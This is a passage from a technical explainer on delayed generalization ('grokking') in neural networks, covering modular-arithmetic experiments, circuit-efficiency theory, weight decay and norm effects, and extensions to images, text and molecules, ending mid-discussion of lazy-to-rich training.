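# Delayed generalization beyond modular arithmetic: from small tasks to language-model pretraining

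## What is delayed generalization?

Delayed generalization, or grokking, is a pattern that some neural networks show in training. The network first learns to get nearly every training example right while still failing on examples it has not seen. As training continues on the same data, its performance seems not to change for a long time. Then it improves on the unseen examples, sometimes to near perfection. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the pattern in *Grokking*, after observing it in small networks learning arithmetic tables. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, trace the behavior itself to a slightly earlier paper on simpler models, by Blanc and colleagues (2020).

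The finding drew attention because it runs against ordinary practice. Engineers usually take a gap between training and test performance as a sign of overfitting, and one common remedy is to stop training early. If large models also generalize late, their developers could learn little from a flat training curve about what more training might bring. But most of the evidence comes from tiny networks. The leading explanation for those networks is roughly that training with a penalty on large weights favors general rules over memorized answers. It is much harder to determine whether this explanation also applies to large models.

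### Basic terms

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In the tasks below, it takes an input, such as two numbers to add, and gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. It is close to zero when that probability is near one, about 4.6 when the network gives 97 options equal probability, and higher when it gives nearly all the probability to a wrong answer. The training loss is the average loss over the training examples. Each training step changes the weights slightly to lower this average, using either all the examples or a random batch of them. An epoch is one full pass through the training set.

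Accuracy is a cruder measure, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. A model that gets 40 predictions right and 10 wrong has an accuracy of 80%. Training accuracy uses the examples the network trains on, and test (or validation) accuracy uses examples held back from training.

Loss can keep moving after accuracy has stopped. At 100% training accuracy the network can still lower its loss by making the right logits larger, and for that it needs larger weights. As D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, point out, nothing in the loss itself stops this growth. Weight decay does. In its simplest form, each step computes

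new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × gradient of the loss

where η is the learning rate (the step size) and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, which are common settings in this research, every weight shrinks by 0.1% per step. A weight that does nothing to lower the loss therefore loses half its size in about 700 steps. The overall size of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares, is the parameter norm.

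A network is overparameterized if it has more than enough parameters to memorize its training data. A test is in-distribution if it uses new cases of the kind seen in training, and out-of-distribution if its cases differ from those in some specified way. For a network trained on sums of five-digit numbers, other five-digit sums are an in-distribution test and ten-digit sums are an out-of-distribution test.

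### The arithmetic experiments

Power and colleagues used tables of operations on two inputs, like a multiplication table with some cells blank. Many of the operations were modular, meaning that the numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. For example, 90 + 10 equals 3 modulo 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits or order, so it could learn about the number 12 only from the equations that contained it.

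Their best-known run trained a network on division modulo 97. The full table has 9,312 equations, and half of them were used for training. The network was a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) with about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols. That is more than 80 for every training equation, so the network had ample capacity to memorize them.

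The network did memorize the training equations, reaching close to perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. At the team's usual batch size, a million steps is roughly 100,000 passes through the same 4,656 equations. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it came down.

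The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. For a table of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues measured how long the network took to reach 99% validation accuracy. With around 25–30% of the table in training, removing another 1% of the data added 40–50% to the median time, so five such cuts would multiply it by five to eight. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed, and if anything got shorter. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together and the delay mostly vanished. On some operations, the networks did not generalize within the allotted steps. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorized the training data, even with 95% of the table.

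Power and colleagues ran their famous division experiment without weight decay to show how late generalization can begin, as the paper's appendix explains. Most of their other runs used weight decay. It improved generalization more than anything else they tried, and more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives.

### What the network learned

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took one of these networks apart. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay, for 40,000 epochs. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, and test accuracy followed after around 10,000 epochs. From the finished weights they worked out the rule that the network was using, which nobody had programmed or expected. It treats addition as rotation:

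1. The first layer places each number on a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and the network represents it by the sine and cosine of that angle.
2. The middle layers add the two angles, using the school identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its partner for the sine. Going past a full turn leads back to the start, which is exactly what "modulo 113" requires.
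3. The output layer gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)). This is at its maximum, 1, when c is the correct sum.
4. The network does all this for five values of k at once and adds up the scores.

For 100 + 50 with k = 1, the two rotations add up to 150/113 of a turn, which is one full turn plus 37/113, so the answer is 37. With a single circle, the right answer leads only narrowly, because the runner-up scores about 0.998. With five circles, only the right answer scores 1 on all of them, and its lead is much clearer.

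To check this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies (the values of k) raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the network's predictions slightly worse.

Researchers call a mechanism of this kind, one that turns inputs into outputs inside a network, a circuit. The rotation rule is a generalizing circuit, because it works for pairs that the network has never seen. A memorizing circuit stores the training answers case by case. Knowing what the finished rule looked like, Nanda and colleagues could go back and measure how much of it was present at earlier points in training. They found three phases:

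- **Memorization, up to epoch 1,400.** Training loss falls. The five frequencies play no part yet, and deleting them makes no real difference.
- **Formation of the rule, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Training and test loss both stay flat. But deleting the five frequencies does more and more damage to performance on the training set, so the network increasingly relies on the rule for answers that it had already memorized. The parameter norm falls.
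- **Removal of the memorized answers, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The parameter norm drops sharply, and test loss suddenly drops with it.

So the test curve jumps only after about 8,000 epochs in which the rule was forming with little visible effect on that curve. In an earlier write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) explain that even a partial memorizing circuit gives very bad answers on unseen pairs, which hides the rule's effect until weight decay has removed the circuit. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still treats grokking as the setting where this way of tracking hidden progress has been demonstrated most completely.

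Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, because the rule fits the training data equally well with smaller weights. Their networks did not generalize at all without weight decay or some other form of regularization (a constraint that discourages overfitting), but the division run of Power and colleagues generalized without weight decay. Noise may partly explain the difference. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, while Power and colleagues normally used random batches and found that such noise also helps generalization. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also derives a delay without weight decay, in a much simpler statistical model. Weight decay is probably one of several causes of late generalization, which is a good reason to keep it out of the definition.

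### A strict definition

People use the word "grokking" loosely, sometimes for any ability that appears late. A stricter definition has three parts:

1. The network has fitted its training data.
2. At that time, and for long afterwards, it fails on unseen cases of the same task.
3. Further training on the same data closes the gap.

Xu and colleagues prove that all three can hold in ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights. They measure the delay from the last step at which training error is above a small threshold to the first step at which test error falls below a larger one. By choosing a weak enough weight decay, they can make this delay as long as they like, and the test error still ends up as small as required. A linear model has no layers and nothing like a rotation rule, so a late rise in test performance is not in itself evidence that a network has discovered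 an algorithm. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* makes the related point that learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are separate events, and that similar curves can have different causes.

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measure the delay as the number of epochs between 99% training accuracy and 98% validation accuracy. They set the validation threshold lower to avoid counting the many epochs that some runs spend just above 98%. They call grokking consistent only if all ten repeats of a run show a delay. On modular division, their smaller networks generalized with no delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorize the training set. Larger networks memorize faster, and past a certain size they memorized before they generalized. For the largest tables, no network size they tried gave a delay in all ten repeats.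 Overparameterization is therefore not enough to produce a delay. Nanda, looking back on the 2022 write-up, called grokking "a fragile and transitionary state" because with slightly more data the network generalizes at once, and with slightly less it just memorizes.

The definition excludes several patterns that can look similar on a graph. If training and test accuracy rise slowly together, the network is just learning slowly. If a model improves after it receives new data, the new data may be the reason. A late rise in accuracy on an out-of-distribution test differs from a late rise on held-out examples similar to the training data, because the network may have generalized to those examples long before.

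### Why pretraining is different

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in building a language model. The model reads a vast amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes a model released with its data and intermediate versions. It has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 5.1 trillion tokens, about 95% of them from web pages and the rest from sources such as code, scientific papers and encyclopedias. This amounted to 1.3 epochs, or passes through the dataset, compared with 40,000 for the network of Nanda and colleagues, which trained on about 3,800 sums.

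The balance between parameters and data is reversed as well. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that models of the GPT type can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate a model with 8 billion parameters holds under 4 gigabytes. They cite one of that size whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes, nearly two thousand times as much. Such a model is large, but with respect to its whole training set it is not overparameterized. (Morris and colleagues also write of "grokking", but they mean a change that appears as the dataset outgrows the model's capacity, which is not the same as a delay within one training run.)

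Developers now repeat data more often because good text is running short. Chai and Xiong (2026) find in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that a second pass is worth nearly as much as fresh text, and that the average value of repeated tokens falls to half that of fresh ones after roughly four to ten passes, depending on the training budget. Four to ten passes is still thousands of times less repetition than in the arithmetic experiments.

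All three parts of the definition are hard to apply to language-model pretraining. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) describe most of the difficulties in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, although they argue that a form of grokking does occur in pretraining. It is hard to say when the model has "fitted" its data, because the loss levels off at different times for different kinds of text. The loss can even be low on passages the model has not reached yet, which it cannot have memorized. "Unseen cases of the same task" are also hard to identify. The model trains on predicting tokens, but its developers test it on benchmark questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects, where performance may improve on quite different schedules. Web text also contains duplicates and leaked test questions, so the model may have seen some of the "unseen" cases.

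The requirement of further training on the same data is the hardest to meet. When pretraining makes nearly a single pass over the data, almost every step brings new text, so a late gain on a benchmark may come from text the model has trained on in the meantime. Li and colleagues therefore adapt the definition and look for benchmark scores that rise sharply long after the loss on a related group of training texts has levelled off. Researchers can measure this in a real pretraining run, but it no longer separates the effect of training longer from the effect of more data.

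## Why would training replace memorization with a general rule?

A network that has memorized its training examples already has near-zero training loss, so it is not obvious why more training would change how it gets its answers. Nanda and colleagues suggested that weight decay causes the change. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) develops this suggestion into a theory and tests its predictions, mainly on the same task, addition modulo 113.

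### Efficiency

In this theory the network minimizes the sum of two terms:

total loss = cross-entropy + α × ½P²

Cross-entropy is the ordinary training loss, P is the parameter norm, and α is a constant that sets how much large weights cost.

Once the network gets every training example right, larger logits still lower the training loss, but the larger weights needed to produce them raise the weight penalty. Training settles where these two effects balance.

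One circuit is more efficient than another if it has a smaller parameter norm when both are scaled to produce the same logits on the training data. A network that shifts its reliance from a less efficient circuit to a more efficient one can keep the same logits with a smaller weight penalty. Its total loss then falls even though its training accuracy was already perfect.

This could explain why a rule wins, but not why it wins late. For a delay, the theory needs three ingredients:

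1. The network can fit the training data in two ways, with a memorizing circuit that fails on new cases or a generalizing circuit that works on them.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. The network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly.

Nanda and colleagues had already found the rule for modular addition and shown that it keeps growing long after the network has memorized the data, but the claim about efficiency still needed evidence.

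### A model with two circuits

To check that the three ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a simulation that leaves out nearly everything else. Each circuit is a fixed lookup table. On a training example, both tables give a logit of 1 to the right answer and 0 to all others. On a test example, the generalizing table gives 1 to the right answer and the memorizing table gives 1 to a wrong one. The network's logits are

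w_G × generalizing table + w_M × memorizing table

so training can only strengthen or weaken each circuit, by changing the weights w_G and w_M.

To control the speed of learning, the simulation makes each weight the product of two subweights. The gradient for one subweight is proportional to the value of the other, so a small second subweight makes the first grow slowly. Both first subweights start at 0. The second starts at 1 for the memorizing circuit and at 0.005 for the generalizing circuit, so the generalizing circuit's initial gradient is 200 times smaller. Its two subweights speed up each other's growth as they get larger, so the circuit develops very slowly at first and then quickly.

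The generalizing circuit is more efficient because it has a smaller norm at the same weight. At a weight of 1, its norm is 1 and the memorizing circuit's norm is 2. At any other weight w, each of these norms is multiplied by w^(1/κ), with κ set to 1.2. The formula comes from simple networks with κ layers, where multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^κ.

With all three ingredients in place, the generalizing circuit hardly grew until about step 2,500. Then it took over from the memorizing circuit, and both the test loss and the total norm fell. When Varma and colleagues raised the generalizing circuit's norm to 4, making it the less efficient of the two, it never grew. When they started both circuits with equal subweights, test loss fell at the same time as training loss.

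They also worked out where training should end. If κ is below 2, each circuit's final weight is proportional to its norm (measured at a weight of 1) raised to the power −2κ/(2−κ). For κ = 1.2 the power is −3, so a circuit with half the norm gets eight times the weight, and a little memorization remains. If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit gets all the weight. This is because the penalty on a circuit with weight w grows as w^(2/κ). Below κ = 2, each extra unit of weight adds more penalty than the one before, so splitting the weight between the two circuits keeps the total penalty lowest. Above κ = 2, each extra unit adds less, and the total is lowest when one circuit has all the weight.

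The simulation shows that these ingredients can produce a delay. Whether real networks have them is a separate question.

### The critical dataset size

To see why the rule should be the more efficient circuit, suppose a network has reached the lowest possible total loss on 1,000 examples, and we add one more. If the network already predicts the new example well, it doesn't need to change. If it gets the example wrong, the cross-entropy jumps, and the network needs a larger norm to bring it down. On average, the extra example cannot make the best solution more efficient, because a solution with the same logits and a smaller norm would already have had a lower total loss on the first 1,000.

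A general rule already works on new examples, so its efficiency stays the same as the dataset grows. A memorizing circuit has to store nearly every added example, so it needs a larger parameter norm to produce the same logits. With only a handful of examples, memorizing should still be more efficient. The two circuits are equally efficient at an intermediate size, called the critical dataset size.

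As a hypothetical example, suppose that, for a certain size of logit, memorizing requires 0.1 units of squared norm per example, while the rule requires 150 units in total. With D examples, the weight-decay term is α × ½ × 0.1D for memorizing and α × ½ × 150 for the rule. These are equal when 0.1D = 150, so the critical dataset size is 1,500 examples. Memorizing 500 examples requires 50 units, a third as much as the rule, while memorizing 6,000 requires 600 units, four times as much as the rule.

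The constant α cancels out, so the theory predicts that stronger weight decay may make the change happen sooner but should not affect the critical dataset size.

The critical size can also be larger than the whole table, in which case no amount of data would make the rule more efficient than memorization. That may be why the networks trained by Power and colleagues only memorized x³ + xy² + y, though the networks may simply have failed to find a rule.

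### Four tests

Varma and colleagues tested their predictions on one-layer transformers trained with AdamW, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately.

They first measured efficiency. They trained some networks on sums with random answers, which could only be memorized because there was no rule to find. They trained others on large datasets so that they would use only the rule, and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the rotation rule's trigonometric pattern. They then varied the dataset size, weight decay and random starting weights, and compared the norms of networks with similar logits. As predicted, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm when they had more examples to store, while the networks using the rule did not. But results varied a lot with the starting weights, and at the extremes a memorizing network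 could be more efficient than one that used the rule.

The theory makes two more predictions about a network that has learned the rule and then continues training on less data. If the new dataset is below the critical size, memorizing is more efficient, so the network should go back to it, which Varma and colleagues call "ungrokking". The critical size should also not depend on the strength of weight decay. To test this, they trained networks on the full table of sums and then on only a small part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the remaining sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Final accuracy changed sharply at a certain dataset size, and its curve was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, as predicted. Nine further tasks gave broadly similar results, and in most of them the threshold again did not depend on weight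 decay.

These are the most convincing tests. Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, but here the networks received nothing new and only lost some of their training examples. The result is also hard to reconcile with other explanations of grokking, as Varma pointed out in a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety research podcast. If a network generalizes late because it takes a long time to find a good representation of the numbers, it is hard to see why it would then give that representation up.

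In the fourth test, Varma and colleagues looked for networks that generalize late but only partially ("semi-grokking"). Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of them. The theory allows semi-grokking but does not require it. The researchers trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six showed clear partial generalization at the end of training, including one with a test accuracy of 83%.

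Many other runs stayed at a middling accuracy only temporarily. In one run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55% around epoch 8 million and stayed there for 10 million epochs. Then the parameter norm suddenly dropped and accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had found a more efficient version of the rule. They also guess that many of the runs that generalized partially would have generalized fully with more training, so the six runs are weak evidence for a lasting balance between the circuits.

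In the same experiments, the critical dataset size depended on whether the network had already learned the rule. Networks that had learned it kept about 70% test accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach that accuracy. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point would not matter, so Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size an oversimplified concept.

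### Gaps in the theory

The theory depends on weight decay, yet networks sometimes generalize late without it, as in the division run of Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues say this makes their explanation incomplete but not wrong. They suppose that gradient descent has some other tendency that favors the same circuits, and that weight decay adds to it. This would explain why generalization takes longer with weaker weight decay but can still happen without any.

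The theory also assumes that the rule is slow to learn. In the simulation, it is slow only because 0.005 was chosen as a starting value. On other kinds of data, very large initial weights may cause the slowness. Varma told Filan that the cause was still largely unexplained, and mentioned an idea from Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris. A rule may need several parts that are useless without each other, whereas a network can memorize one example at a time and benefit from each immediately.

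The model also treats the two circuits as more separate than they are in real networks. It gives each circuit its own parameters and lets them interact only through the sum of their logits, which Varma described to Filan as "completely unrealistic". In a real network that memorizes and later generalizes, much of the parameter norm comes from the same weights in both states. The theory also gives no way to calculate the critical dataset size in advance.

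The theory's more exact predictions have done worse. The formula w^(1/κ) implies a power law between a circuit's norm and its logits, so multiplying the norm by some factor should multiply the logits by that factor to the power κ. Shah has said that the team initially expected real circuits to follow this law, but that basically all of the evidence seemed to contradict it. Shah left open the possibility of a confounding factor, since networks trained on random answers may differ from the memorizing circuits that arise in normal training. The tests therefore support the theory's claims about which circuit needs less norm to produce the same logits and when that changes, but not its formula for how much norm each circuit needs.

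### Delay without weight decay

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) explains that networks without weight decay often fail to generalize because the computer rounds their learning signal down to zero.

Prieto and colleagues found that soon after a network has fitted its training data, the updates mostly enlarge all its logits, which changes no answers. As the logits grow, the softmax formula adds numbers of very different sizes. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything much smaller than a ten-millionth to 1 leaves exactly 1. With two possible answers, this happens when the right answer's logit exceeds the other by about 17. The computed probability of the right answer is then exactly 1, so the loss is exactly zero and the gradient through that answer's logit vanishes.

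Their experiments support this account. With moderately large datasets and no weight decay, networks began to generalize, then stopped abruptly when the rounding errors appeared. More precise 64-bit arithmetic delayed this. Setting the same gradients to zero by hand stopped generalization in a very similar way.

Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. Trained on 40% of the sums modulo 113 without weight decay, a network with ordinary softmax had never done better than chance on the test. With the new function, the network generalized after a delay, even though its parameter norm rose substantially. Delayed generalization therefore doesn't require weight decay or a falling norm.

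They could also remove the delay. The gradient has one part that points along the current weights and only scales them, and another part at right angles to it. Their modified optimizer keeps only the second part:

new gradient = gradient − (weights · gradient / weights · weights) × weights

where the dots stand for multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer with this optimizer reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. In this view, weight decay helps mainly because it pulls the weights back along the scaling direction. The delay is the time the network spends on scaling before the cost of larger weights outweighs the gain.

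This changes the role of weight decay, but it does not necessarily conflict with circuit efficiency. An update at right angles to the weights barely changes their norm, so the network has to lower its loss by getting larger logits from the same norm, which is what efficiency means. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li had also proved that in certain networks, plain gradient descent keeps increasing the right answer's lead relative to the size of the weights, even after training accuracy reaches 100%. Varma and colleagues cited this work as a possible source of the other tendency they had in mind. Rounding errors would explain why that tendency so often fails to appear. The ungrokking results still need an explanation in terms of dataset size, which Prieto and colleagues do not offer.

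In the linear model of Xu and colleagues, weak weight decay caused the delay. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) describes a delay without weight decay, in a model that separates two classes of points with a straight boundary. The correct boundary passes through the origin. The model's boundary is at a distance |b|/‖w‖ from the origin, where w is the list of weights and b is an adjustable offset called the bias.

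Late in training, only the points closest to the boundary still affect the bias. If more of them belong to one class, they push the bias away from zero. With four such points in one class for every three in the other, the bias settles at about 0.14. The boundary then moves back only as ‖w‖ grows. Because ‖w‖ grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, the number of steps needed before the test result improves is exponential in the size of the bias. In this model, unlike in the theory of Varma and colleagues, a growing norm eventually improves the test result.

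The delay was large only on test points chosen to lie near the boundary, where accuracy recovered after about 100,000 epochs. On ordinary test points, accuracy reached 100% within about 100 epochs. Vedantam and colleagues say they do not observe grokking in its usual form, so their result is limited evidence about how a network replaces stored answers with a rule.

### How long the delay lasts

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, return to networks with weight decay and ask how long the change takes. Their law is

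delay ≈ constant × (1/γ) × log(V_mem / V_post)

where V_mem is the squared norm when the network has memorized the data, V_post is the squared norm after it generalizes, and γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks. The idea is simple: generalization has to wait until weight decay has brought the norm down to the level of the rule.

In their main setting, addition modulo 97 with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, weight decay alone would shrink the squared norm by about 0.2% per step. The squared norm had to fall by a factor of 13, from about 3,900 to 300, which should take ln(13)/0.002, or about 1,300 steps. The measured delay averaged 1,000 steps. But the squared norm fell by only about 0.14% per step, which gives a predicted delay of about 1,800 steps. The law leaves the constant open, so a better test is whether it predicts how the delay changes between settings.

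The predictions hold fairly well here. Truong and colleagues did 293 training runs. All 40 runs with weight decay between 0.1 and 1 generalized, on average at step 12,700 with the weakest setting and step 2,100 with the strongest. When they varied the modulus, the measured delays had a correlation of 0.91 with the predicted delays. Their forecasts for individual runs, made at the moment of memorization, were off by about 35% on average.

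Outside that range of weight decay, most runs failed:

| Weight decay | Runs that generalized |
|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 20 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 40 of 40 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 |

With a weight decay of 2, the norm was already so low at memorization that almost no gap remained. The failures at low weight decay are less informative because they show only that those networks had not generalized within 15,000 steps. Going by the results at 0.1, a network with a weight decay of 0.01 would need something like 100,000 steps.

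The law also implies that generalization can be delayed only if the norm is higher at memorization than after generalization. Truong and colleagues tested this on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few specific bits in a string contain an odd number of ones. In all 15 runs, the norm was higher at the end than at memorization, and there was no delay. But their proof assumes weight decay. The networks of Prieto and colleagues generalized late while their norm was rising, so the law describes only one way a delay can arise.

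### Changes after generalization

The network keeps changing after its test accuracy has risen. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked the effective rank of the embedding, the table of values the network uses to represent each input number. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions the table uses. A rotation rule with five frequencies needs only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency.

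In small networks without attention, trained on arithmetic modulo 59, the embedding was still far from its final form when test accuracy rose. In the networks that generalized fastest on addition, its effective rank was about 50 at that point and eventually fell to about 7. The median gap between generalization and this compression was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to generalize. Truong held the overall parameter norm fixed in these runs, so a falling norm cannot have caused the compression.

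The size of the gap depends on the architecture. In a transformer without LayerNorm, a common component that rescales the signals inside a network, 87% of the compression had already happened when test accuracy rose. Adding only LayerNorm reduced this to 25%. These comparisons used few repeats, so the exact figures are uncertain, but some compression came after generalization in every architecture Truong tried.

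This fits Varma and colleagues' suspicion that a network can move from one version of a rule to a more efficient one, although low rank is not the same as high efficiency. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) points out that the compression usually comes after both memorization and the rise in test accuracy, so timing alone cannot show which of the two causes it. The practical risk is measuring too early. In Truong's networks without attention, the effective rank when test accuracy rose was typically three to five times its final value.

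## Does it happen with images, text and molecules?

Modular arithmetic is an unusual task for a neural network, because a network that has not found the exact rule does little better than guessing. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced delayed generalization on all three of the more ordinary tasks they tried, by using small training sets and making the networks' initial weights several times larger than usual.

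### The three tasks

The first task was to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. The second was to decide whether a film review from IMDb is positive or negative. The third was to predict the polarizability of small molecules, or how easily an electric field shifts their electrons.

A network starts with random weights, and standard formulas set their typical size. Liu and colleagues multiplied all the initial weights by a constant factor:

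| Task | Network | Training examples | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 layers, 200 units wide | 1,000 | 9 | Test accuracy rises long after training accuracy |
| Film reviews | 2-layer LSTM, which reads word by word | 1,000 | 6 | Training data fitted within 100 steps, test accuracy rises from about step 1,000 |
| Molecules | Graph network, which passes signals between atoms | 200 | 3 | Test loss falls sharply at about step 10,000 |

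The digit experiment used 1,000 of the 60,000 available training images and replaced cross-entropy with the squared difference between the network's outputs and the right answer. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, used a similar setup but multiplied the initial weights by 8. Their network reached 88% test accuracy by step 100,000, long after it had fitted the training images. The choice of loss matters a lot. With cross-entropy, *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent Toward the Rich Learning Regime* (2026) produced the delay on digits by using only 200 images and multiplying the initial weights by 100.

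The result on film reviews is the weakest. Liu and colleagues call the signal weak, and their comparison changes both the size of the weights and the weight decay. The network with enlarged weights had a weight decay of 1, while the network with standard weights, which generalized early, had none.

The molecule experiment is a fairer comparison because neither network had weight decay. The test loss fell late and sharply when the initial weights were three times the standard size, but there was no delay with standard weights. Weight decay cannot have caused the late fall, so Liu and colleagues suppose that some tendency of training itself has a similar effect.

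### Training loss and test loss at different norms

To explain the delay, Liu and colleagues measured a network's training and test loss at different parameter norms. For each norm, they trained the network and rescaled its weights back to that norm after every step.

On small datasets, the training loss curve was L-shaped, with high loss at very small weight norms and almost none at larger ones. The test loss curve was U-shaped, with low loss only in a middle range. A network that starts with a norm above this range soon fits the training data. The gradient is then almost zero, and weight decay slowly shrinks the weights until their norm falls within the range. On large datasets of reviews and molecules, the two curves had similar shapes, so this kind of delay could not occur.

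If weight decay does all the work, the delay takes the same form as in the norm-separation law. The number of steps needed is about

ln(initial norm / norm at which the network generalizes) / (ηλ)

With an initial norm nine times too large and a learning rate η of 0.001, the formula gives about 22,000 steps when the weight decay λ is 0.1 and about 2,200 when it is 1. On the digits, the time to generalize was roughly inversely proportional to weight decay between 0.1 and 1, as predicted. With weaker decay, the networks generalized sooner than the formula predicts.

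Arithmetic shows the delay even with standard initial weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this to arithmetic depending much more than digit recognition on how the network represents its inputs. The pixels of a digit are already informative, so a network with a mediocre representation still gets most digits right. With a poor representation of numbers, it can only memorize sums, which increases the norm of its weights. In their transformer, the norm peaked during overfitting, then fell below its initial value as the network generalized. The standard initial norm was therefore too large for the solution the network eventually reached.

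*Omnigrok* tested whether the weight norm affects the delay by training a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 with its norm fixed at 0.8 times the standard initial value. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together. This is good evidence that the norm affects the delay in arithmetic, but the paper did not run the same control on digits, reviews or molecules. In the comments on *Paper Summary: Omnigrok*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the paper's authors agreed that fixing the norm sounds too simple to work for every task.

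Later work supports the idea that the norm influences generalization, but not that a network must enter a narrow range of norms to generalize. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held networks at different norms while they learned modular addition. The networks generalized at every norm tested, but took much longer at higher norms. In the main series of runs, the delay was proportional to e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the fixed norm divided by the norm at which an unconstrained network generalizes. Raising ρ by 0.1 therefore roughly doubles the delay. In a short training run, a network held at a high norm would look like one that cannot generalize.

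In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks*, Golechha (2024) found that networks trained on MNIST and IMDb can generalize with weight norms far outside the low range that *Omnigrok* identifies. The range also has a theoretical problem. In many common networks, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes the size of the outputs but not which answer scores highest, so any set of answers possible at one norm is possible at every other. The norm must therefore matter because of how it affects training.

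### Lazy and rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain this effect through the network's features, which are the quantities its inner layers compute from an input, such as whether part of an image contains a curved stroke. In lazy training, the features barely change from their random start, and the network fits the data by learning how to combine them. In rich training, the features themselves change to suit the task.

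Large initial weights make training lazy because tiny relative changes are enough to fit the data. Consider a toy network with two weights, u and v, whose output is u × v × x. Suppose that fitting the data requires the product uv to rise by 1. If both weights start at 1, each has to grow by about 41%. If both start at 10, each has to grow by only 0.5%. When the changes are this small, the network behaves almost like a linear model:

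f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ stands for the initial weights, and the gradient ∇f(w₀) supplies a fixed set of features.

A lazy network can fit every training example and still fail on new ones if its initial features are poorly suited to the task. In Kumar and colleagues' main example, the network must learn the square of a weighted sum of D input numbers. This takes on the order of D² examples with fixed features, but only on the order of D if the network adapts its features. For 100 inputs, that is very roughly 10,000 examples versus 100. With an intermediate number of examples, the network first fits the training data lazily and generalizes badly, then improves once its features begin to change. With much more data, even the lazy solution would generalize, so there would be no delay.

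Multiplying a network's output by a large constant also makes it lazy, which let Kumar and colleagues separate laziness from the norm. Starting from *Omnigrok*'s setup for digits, they reduced this constant without changing the size of the initial weights, and the delay shrank smoothly and then vanished. They also trained a small network on modular addition with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it generalized late while its norm was rising. On this evidence, enlarging the initial weights delays generalization on digits because it makes training lazy, and the norm is only one of several ways to control laziness.

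Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, prove that the change from lazy to rich training can be sudden. In the networks they study, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, where L is a fixed number that usually grows with the number of layers. The initial weights are a fixed pattern multiplied by a large factor α, and weight decay λ is small. The proof follows the weights over time t, which is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate:

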